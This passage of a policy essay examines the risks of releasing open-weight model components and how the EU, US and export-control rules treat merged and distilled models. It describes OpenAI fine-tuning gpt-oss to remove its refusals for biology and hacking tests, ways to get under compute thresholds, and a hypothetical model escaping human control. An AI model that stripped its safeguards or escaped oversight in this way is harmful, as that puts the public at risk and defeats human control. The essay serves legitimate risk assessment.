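The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further for biology, with a web browser, and separately for hacking, with a terminal. They compared the results with three open models and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse biology requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

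| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

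Training gpt-oss for hacking on 264 challenges from security competitions achieved little. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. In simulated networks, all the models failed every task unless they received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, so better general models could overcome them without any training in hacking.

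Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added because the team fine-tuned only their own model. They lacked the capacity to do the same for the others. With equal fine-tuning, the 3-to-5-point lead over DeepSeek R1 might have shrunk or disappeared.

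Other choices could have made the estimate too low. The training data were limited and the tools were simple, and Wallace and colleagues list combining gpt-oss with other language models among the untried methods that might have raised its scores. They compared gpt-oss with each rival separately, which shows whether it was better than any one of them, but its marginal contribution also includes what people could do with it and the other public components together. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so what people connect to a model can matter a great deal. The biology and hacking tests also did not cover the version with vision that others built within weeks.

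### Assessments in 2026

Testing under hostile fine-tuning has since become a standard recommendation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls it a crucial step for open releases. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour.

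Government institutes now regularly compare new open models with earlier ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading models. According to Digital Today, it scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, previously the top-scoring Chinese model, a gap that CAISI said made it three times as likely to solve a given task. This was a large improvement on what was public, even though the model was well behind the best closed ones, so how important a release looks can depend on the baseline.

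CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). It was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Kapoor and colleagues made their low estimate for automated flaw-finding in early 2024, and it would need redoing for models like this. CAISI published its assessment 22 days after the weights came out, too late for anyone to withhold them.

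The timing was better for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes jointly tested the model's hacking ability before the weights were due, as they report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), written after the company released its Inkling models, proposes asking both whether a model is safe and whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready for it.

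The most detailed recent guidance comes from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) combine a comparison against existing models with a search for the worst case. They include merging and distillation among the modifications developers should consider, so the assessment covers recombination. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in a model's training data, tools or form of release.

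Their framework covers only general models near the frontier, though, so it would not apply to an encoder or a narrow specialist. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. This is sensible for a model used alone, but A and B in the earlier example could both qualify for lighter checks.

### When the baseline creeps upward

A rule that limits only the marginal contribution of each release can allow a large total increase in small steps. Suppose each release may raise the public score by at most 15 points. Five releases that add 12 points each would all pass and together raise the score from 0 to 60. The result is different if the regulator fixes the baseline or limits the total.

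| Rule | Releases that pass | Final public score |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15 above whatever is public now | 5 | 60 |
| At most 15 above the original baseline | 1 | 12 |
| At most 50 in total | 4 | 48 |

Many authors have objected to judging each release only by the risk it adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small marginal risks could keep adding up until an unacceptably dangerous technology is released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against earlier ones "a slippery slope", because nobody can withdraw open weights and the baseline can only rise. Wallace and colleagues raise the problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

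*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline is one without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or one that includes the riskiest models now available. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

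The problem gets worse if S includes models that people only expect others to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the other four would have caused the cancer anyway, so every mine's marginal contribution is zero even though the worker gets cancer.

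A fixed baseline avoids this, and some researchers already use one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk without any language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimate how much the models add. However, the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, points out that fixed standards could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum also accepts that moving baselines can cause "risk creep".

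Anthropic and OpenAI gave a related defence of moving baselines in the frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed. They reasoned that if a competitor has already released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, keeping their own safeguards at full strength may do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI added that, to relax its safeguards, it would have to confirm the situation rigorously, announce any change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

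That defence has some force for open weights. Suppose someone has already raised the public score to 60. A limit of 50 would block every new component, including ones that add nothing, without reducing what people can build. A regulator could instead block a component only if the score with it included is above 50 and it adds more than, say, 2 points. But ten releases that each add 2 points would raise the score from 60 to 80, so the regulator would also need to cap their total.

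A total limit also makes the decision depend on the order of publication again. The fifth publisher in the table adds no more than each of the first four, but is the only one the rule blocks. There seems to be no way to avoid this while letting people publish one at a time. The regulator can prevent creep by blocking whoever comes last, or treat equal additions equally and let the total grow.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends should change their release thresholds. They also argue that the acceptable level of risk depends on how well society can absorb harm. On that view, the acceptable level could rise as defences improve, but not simply because other developers have released more.

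A second model that can do nothing the first cannot adds no capability, but it can still cause accidents of its own. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could roughly double the chance that at least one escapes.

### Models that are safe only alone

Williams and colleagues list conditions under which matching a competitor's weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. One condition, which they rate as unlikely to hold, is that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together.

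In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that people can misuse models together even when each model passes its own safety test. In several kinds of misuse, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone. A perfectly aligned model could contribute to the misuse without producing a malicious output. They therefore recommend that safety testers examine models together.

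This is direct evidence against a rule that tests each component separately. It also widens the set S, because someone can use a closed model through its developer's website alongside an open one, and a list of public weights would leave out the closed model. Making weights unmergeable would not protect against this kind of misuse.

In the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that safety depends mostly on how and where people use a model. A fraudulent email can look like any other email when the harm is in the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write such emails would be to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as filters that detect dangerous links, and they recommend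 assessing marginal risk. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

The argument supports looking at components in combination, since a component's context includes everything people can attach to it. But it also casts doubt on any release rule that relies on testing, because no test can cover every context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

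The reply is stronger where a model supplies an ability that is otherwise scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor note that information about pathogens is already online and that the hard part for an attacker is the practical work. OpenAI's tests a year later measured help with that kind of work, and gpt-oss did better than the other open models at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures. In the earlier example of a ten-step project, withholding the narrow module would keep the chance of success low even with the rest of the system already open, provided no other public component could do the module's step.

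## How do AI laws count models made from other models?

Most AI laws count the compute used to train each model, rather than measuring what a new component adds to what is already public. This works badly when someone makes a model by merging others, which uses almost no compute. The European Union's guidance is the most detailed. It counts the compute behind merged weights, but another part of it may leave nobody with legal duties for the merged model. American laws are less specific and set higher thresholds.

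The EU's AI Act allows general-purpose models to be released openly, but it places duties on a model's provider, usually the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the European market. Providers must document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. If a model has what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks, whether or not it is open-source.

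The European Commission published the details in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It formally adopted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a University of Trento summary. The summary was last updated in May 2026 and gives the same thresholds as the July text. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

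### Which models are general-purpose?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That is roughly enough compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality, but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

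A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model can be general-purpose without meeting the criterion if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The guidelines list several narrow models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models for playing chess or predicting the weather do not meet the criterion because they generate none of the listed outputs. Models that transcribe speech or write songs from lyrics do meet it, but the Commission would still exclude them if they could do nothing else competently.

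Like a weather model, a vision encoder would fall outside these rules because it outputs lists of numbers. If someone attaches it to a language model, the result can generate text, but the language model was probably general-purpose already. So the encoder's publisher has no duty under the rules to find out what it adds to a general model.

### Adding up the compute behind merged weights

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under paragraph 121 of the July text, the compute used to train existing weights counts toward a new model's total if someone merges or averages those weights or starts training from them. The wording also seems to cover expert modules placed side by side and an encoder joined to a language model.

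Suppose a public base model took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and five companies each fine-tune a copy of it with another 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Each fine-tuned model totals 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold. Merging all five gives

8 × 10<sup>24</sup> + 5 × (5 × 10<sup>23</sup>) = 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

which is just above it.

This calculation counts the base model once, which makes sense because its developer trained it only once. But the guidelines do not explain how to treat compute that several merged models share. Someone who added up the models' separate totals would get a much higher figure.

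| Fine-tuned models merged | Total, counting the base once | Total, counting the base every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.85 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 0.90 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.70 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 0.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.55 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4 | 1.00 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.40 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 | 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Five models are needed to cross the threshold if the base counts once, because four only equal it, but two are enough if the base counts every time.

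The guidelines also accept estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. An honest estimate of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore be acceptable for a merged model whose true total was 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and it would not trigger the presumption.

The compute total is also a weak indicator of what the merged model can do. It is the same whether the five companies each taught the model a different useful skill or all taught it the same one. Random merges of public fine-tunes, for example, have brought only small gains. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced models, but the provider bears the burden of proof (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). In late 2026, providers should often be able to show this for a merged model barely above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

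The guidelines are less clear about how merging affects the lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Paragraph 121 refers only to cumulative compute, the measure that the guidelines use for systemic risk. For other models, they count "compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model" but do not specify whether this includes updates made before a merger. This could matter for small open projects such as FlexOlmo, whose public starting model took about 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Counting the experts' earlier training could push an assembly built on that model past 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

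Paragraph 121 does not seem to cover systems that keep their models separate. A program that sends each question to the most suitable model does not combine the models' weights, so there is no single model whose compute could be added up. The same is true of a language model that runs a specialist model as a separate program.

### Why distillation counts for less

Paragraph 122 lists compute that providers can leave out of the total, including compute used to train the teacher models in distillation, generate publicly accessible synthetic data, and run evaluations. Compute used to generate private synthetic data does count. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total.

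Two similar models can therefore have very different totals. Suppose someone distils the five fine-tuned models from the earlier example, and this takes 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, including the compute for generating answers.

| Method | Compute that counts | Total | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the five models | Base and five fine-tunes | 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Distil them into the original base | Base and distillation | 8.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
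| Merge them, then distil them into the result | Base, five fine-tunes and distillation | 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Distil them into a smaller model that took 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Smaller model and distillation | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

In all three studies that compared distillation with merging, the best distillation method kept more of the specialists' gains than merging did. The guidelines can therefore assign less compute to a distilled model than to a merged one, even when the distilled model is more capable. This lower count would not apply to Chang and colleagues' best student, because it started from an average of the specialists, as in the third row.

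The exclusion has some practical justification, because a developer who distils another company's closed model usually cannot find out how much compute went into it. The Commission gives a similar reason for leaving out public synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. But this means a developer could lower its official compute total by publishing the data it generated.

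DeepSeek-V4 shows how the difference could matter for a real model, because its estimated pretraining compute was only 3% below the threshold. If DeepSeek had merged its specialists instead of distilling them, the compute used to train them would have counted, and anything above 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would have crossed the threshold. Under paragraph 122, that compute does not count. (Other training after pretraining may have taken V4 across anyway.)

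### When one provider makes all the parts

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Under paragraph 23, anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to the model is part of the same model's development, whether before or after release. The paragraph mentions distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

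This could change the result of the earlier example. If one company trained the base and made all five fine-tunes, they might count as a single model that reached 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP during the fifth fine-tune, even if nobody merged them. A narrower reading would treat each fine-tune as a separate branch with 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because no single set of weights contains all five updates. The broader reading seems closer to the text, which tells providers to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle".

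The broader reading would also make it harder to get around the threshold by splitting a model. If EMO's developers published parts of their model as separate subject models, the parts would all belong to the same model in the Commission's sense. A developer could instead pretrain each part separately, which would normally produce separate models. But the developer would lose the savings from a shared base, and the parts' compute would count together under paragraph 121 if the developer assembled them before release. If others assembled them, the rules for outside modifiers would apply instead.

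Paragraphs 23 and 122 of the guidelines are hard to reconcile in DeepSeek's case. DeepSeek made the specialists from its own base model, so paragraph 23 suggests that their training belongs to the same model as V4. But the specialists were also teachers in distillation, so paragraph 122 excludes their training. The guidelines do not specify which paragraph takes priority.

### Does merging make someone a provider?

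Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, an indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP otherwise.

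None of the five companies in the example would become a provider by this measure, since each used only about 6% of the base model's compute. Someone who merged their models would use far less. Averaging five models with 100 billion weights each takes about half a trillion operations, less than a trillionth of the 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that would pass the one-third test. Even if the five companies' fine-tuning counted as part of the modification, the total would be only 31% of the base model's compute.

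The merged model could therefore be presumed to have systemic risk without anyone having the duties that follow from that presumption. The base model's developer had no part in the merger and is responsible only for the base, which was trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

There are two good arguments for treating the assembler as the provider anyway. First, the one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change. The Commission justifies it on the grounds that modifications typically involve training on additional data, which takes more compute in larger models. Merging involves no such training, so its compute is a poor guide to how much it changes the model. Second, paragraph 121 refers to a model "created by combining model weights". Someone who creates a model may be its developer, in which case the rules for modifiers would not apply.

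In its published answers to common questions, however, the European Commission treats those who modify a model as providers only in exceptional cases. The only example it gives is a modification that took over a third of the compute used for the original model. The Commission wants most people who build on existing models to be free of providers' duties, and counting every merged model as new would place those duties on many hobbyists.

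The argument from significant change is the more convincing one for a merger with clearly new capabilities, because under the guidelines such a change is the main test and compute is only an indicator. But an assembler relying on the Commission's published answers could reasonably conclude that no duties applied, and a court might have to decide.

Some assemblers would fall outside the rules even if merging did count. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a hobbyist who uploads a merged model may not be covered. Someone who merges models privately for personal use probably wouldn't be either. A company that kept its merged model in-house might still be covered, because the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

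### Enforcement and the threshold in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks after the Commission gained these powers, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

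There appears to be no public case about a merged model so far. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and people still build on many of those models. The Commission can require a provider to recall a model, but a recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold may also change. The Commission can revise it without new legislation, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that dozens of models could soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A higher threshold would exempt the merged model in the example, but the same difficulty would arise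 with larger models.

### American laws

California's *SB 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Foundation models are designed for general use, so most narrow components would fall outside the law regardless of how much compute their training used. The total includes both initial training and later changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The law describes these changes as "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

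Merging could count as a material modification, but SB 53 does not mention it or specify how to add up the compute behind several sets of weights. Suppose the figures in the European example were ten times larger, so that the merged model's compute totalled 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53 would probably apply to a company that had done all the training, but probably not to someone who had only merged models trained by others, because its duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has used or intends to use that much compute. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

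SB 53 does not mention distillation. A student model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would presumably be outside the law, even if its teacher was covered.

New York's legislature dealt with distillation directly in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. The teacher's status thus passes to the student, which is nearly the opposite of the EU's approach. The bill would still miss a student with several specialist teachers if each teacher was below the threshold.

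Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. How New York treats distilled models therefore depends on the amended definition of a frontier model, which may not keep the June wording.

At the federal level, the Commerce Department tried to control exports of model weights in January 2025, through a rule that also covered chips. The rule would have required licences for many exports of closed weights from models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. It exempted published weights, so neither public components nor an openly published merger would have needed a licence. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release could have loosened the controls on closed ones. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to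 take effect, the department announced it would rescind the rule.

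## How do export controls treat parts, subsystems and kits?

Most release rules for AI models are still proposals, but governments have for decades controlled exports of weapons and sensitive equipment that a buyer could obtain in pieces. They list some parts individually, exempt others as too ordinary to matter, and in computing also add up the combined performance of many small chips. Some of these tests would suit model components, but the enforcement behind them mostly would not, because it relies on counting physical goods and knowing who receives them.

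### When one part decides the category of a missile

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among 35 governments to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The MTCR (2017) handbook divides items into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Member governments have agreed to refuse most exports of these. Category II contains smaller parts, materials and test equipment, which governments consider case by case.

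Under the regime's guidelines, a system that includes a Category I item is also Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. For example, a research rocket that is too weak to be Category I on its own still counts as Category I if it has a Category I motor, because a buyer could take the motor out.

The exception would rarely apply to an openly published model, because anyone with the weights can copy an expert module or an encoder out of them. When five models are merged by averaging their weights, nobody can remove one specialist without having the other four, but the average may keep much of that specialist's skill. A rule for models would therefore have to depend on whether the skill survived as well as whether the part could be removed.

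The regime judges some subsystems by how a complete missile performs with them. Its entry for guidance sets, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), covers those that can achieve a system accuracy of 3.33% of the range or better. For a missile with a range of 300 kilometres, that means landing within about 10 kilometres of the target. A guidance set has this accuracy only when installed in a missile. A regulator could similarly define a restricted encoder by the score that a specified public language model reaches with the encoder attached.

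The same entry makes exceptions for guidance sets designed for shorter-range missiles or manned aircraft. An older edition of the MTCR handbook explains that these sets can move down to Category II if the exporter accepts end-use statements and limits on quantity. So identical parts can face lighter controls when the government knows where they are going and how many are being sold.

### Sensitive parts inside ordinary goods

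Forty-two countries coordinate their control lists for goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's own list includes a note on controlled components inside uncontrolled products, which the European Union (2019) and the Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List* (2021) repeat almost word for word. Under the note, exporting an uncontrolled product should not defeat the controls if controlled components are its "principal element" and can feasibly be removed or used for other purposes. To decide whether they are the principal element, exporters weigh the components' quantity and value, the technological know-how involved, and any other special circumstances.

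A controlled infrared detector costing $9,000 would probably be the principal element of a $10,000 weather instrument, so the instrument would need a licence. The same detector probably would not be the principal element of a $2 million factory machine.

The note and the missile rule both depend on a part already being on a control list. They could stop a developer from hiding a restricted specialist module inside a large, harmless model, but they would not cover components A and B if each was below the threshold alone and only the combination crossed it.

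### Putting a valve through the test

No government can list every screw in a missile, so American regulations often control a named item together with its "specially designed" parts. The current definition of that term for dual-use goods took effect in October 2013, according to the *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs most US export controls. The State Department uses a similar definition for weapons.

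The definition covers parts broadly, then excludes ordinary ones. It covers a part whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, as FindLaw's copy of the weapons regulations puts it. It also covers any part for use in or with a controlled item, which includes nearly everything, so the exclusions matter a great deal. The text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, excludes fasteners, washers, springs, wire and solder, whatever their shape. It also excludes any part equivalent in function, performance, form and fit to one used in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production.

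Take a hydraulic valve that helps steer a large rocket:

1. The exporter first looks for an entry that names the valve. The MTCR (2024) annex lists flight control servo valves in Category II. The entry covers those made for certain flight control systems and able to work under strong vibration, above 10 g across a set range of frequencies. A valve that fits this description needs a licence, and the exporter never reaches the "specially designed" test.
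2. If the valve cannot withstand that much vibration, the exporter checks whether another entry covers specially designed parts of the rocket. If one does, it catches the valve at first, because the valve is for use in a controlled item.
3. The exporter then goes through the exclusions. A valve is not a fastener. But if a factory press already in production uses an equivalent valve, and the press is uncontrolled, the exclusion releases this one.

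The bolts that hold the valve in place are easier to classify. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example of a fastener, the exporter only needs to check the exclusions.

The exclusion for equivalent parts resembles the marginal contribution test, because a part that matches one in ordinary use adds little to what buyers can already get. Applied to models, it would exempt a new encoder that only duplicated a public one. The exclusion for fasteners is harder to apply to model components. Bolts are safe to exempt because they all do much the same job, but two adapters of the same size can do very different things. Exempting all small adapters would save regulators from checking hundreds of thousands of files, but they would miss the few that mattered.

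### Chips that add up

The closest precedent in computing is a buyer assembling one powerful system from many weaker chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were fast both at calculating and at communicating with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower communication. In October 2023 the government dropped the communication test and began to measure total performance and performance density, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

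The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the reason for the density test. Without it, buyers could purchase a larger number of smaller AI chips that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones. The two measures are

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits,

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres,

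where TPP stands for total processing performance. The calculation uses the operation length that gives the highest TPP, and counts only the area of logic made with advanced, non-planar transistors. The 2023 rule sorted data centre chips as follows.

| Controls | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
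| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* converts to a TPP of 15,832. Its main chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but the area would also fall by three quarters, so the density would still be 19.4 and the stricter controls would apply. Cutting it into ten equal chips would avoid these controls, because each would have a TPP of 1,583, just below the minimum of 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which adds cost and wastes some of their speed.

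Dividing a chip does not change its density, and a measure of models with the same property would be useful. One candidate is training compute per weight, which by the usual rule of thumb equals six times the number of training tokens, however many weights the model has. A model's parts would therefore score the same as the whole, but so would a tiny, weak model trained on the same text. A minimum size would exempt the tiny model, along with most adapters and encoders.

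The combined skills of separate models are also harder to predict than the combined speed of separate chips. Chip speeds add up fairly predictably, so a regulator can estimate the power of a cluster without building it.

The density test remains in use, but the licensing policy around it has changed twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption against exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips, including the H200, still need a licence, but the government now reviews applications case by case. Total shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

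In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres that rent out computing power. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The November rule also formally rescinded the unenforced rule that would have controlled some closed model weights.

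The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. This is an aggregation rule, which adds separate items together before comparing them with a threshold, so splitting the chips between two linked buildings does not avoid the limit. The control also applies if the data centre changes its customers after the original export. The rule works because someone has to own the chips and keep them running, and that owner can get a licence or stop serving a customer.

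An older control on supercomputers shows how hard it is to foresee what a buyer will add. It applies to systems with a combined capacity of at least 100 petaflops (10<sup>17</sup> high-precision operations per second) in a limited space. During the 2023 consultation, one commenter said that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the limit and quietly upgrade it with parts from other suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporters should evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, but that it did not expect them to obtain statements from every computer user in China. That is a reasonable limit on a seller's duties, but it means such upgrades could go undetected. If two unconnected publishers each released a model component, the first to do so would be in much the same position as the seller, with even less information about the users.

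### When does a kit count as the finished thing?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* describes an "end item" as an assembled product ready for its intended use, needing at most ammunition, fuel or another source of energy. A kit of unassembled parts does not obviously fit that description. The US Supreme Court has examined kits more closely, though in a case about domestic firearms law.

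The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to have licences, check buyers' backgrounds and keep records, and requires makers to put serial numbers on guns. Some companies sold kits of parts without doing any of this, arguing that a kit was not a firearm. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The firearms agency, ATF, responded in 2022 with a rule that extended the Act to some kits. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2, rejecting a claim that the Act could never cover kits.

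The Act defines a firearm as a weapon that fires a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It expressly includes starter guns, the blank-firing pistols used at races. A person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour, using a common power tool. The Court compared this with a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every necessary part. Someone who had never seen the kit before made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court concluded that the kit had to count as readily convertible because a starter gun did.

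The Court declined to say where the category ends, comparing the question to when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. Some kits may be so incomplete or so hard to assemble that nobody could fairly call them weapons, and later cases will have to decide which ones. To judge how readily a kit can become a gun, ATF considers the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and whether any missing parts are available elsewhere.

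Those factors apply well to models and help define the "modest further effort" that limits what counts as a combination of A and B. A developer who published a set of subject models that anyone could rejoin exactly, with instructions, would be offering something close to "Buy Build Shoot". Counting the availability of missing parts would also prevent the developer from avoiding the controls by leaving out a base model that everyone can already download.

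But the Court was considering a complete kit from one seller. ATF accepted that it could not regulate triggers, barrels or magazines sold on their own under this part of the Act, and the ruling does not cover unconnected publishers whose components fit together. The plaintiffs pointed out that Congress had used wider wording elsewhere, such as "any combination of parts" for bombs and other destructive devices. The Court agreed that the definition of a firearm was narrower, but not so narrow that it excluded every kit. A legislature that wanted a release rule to cover separately released components would do better to use the wider wording from the start.

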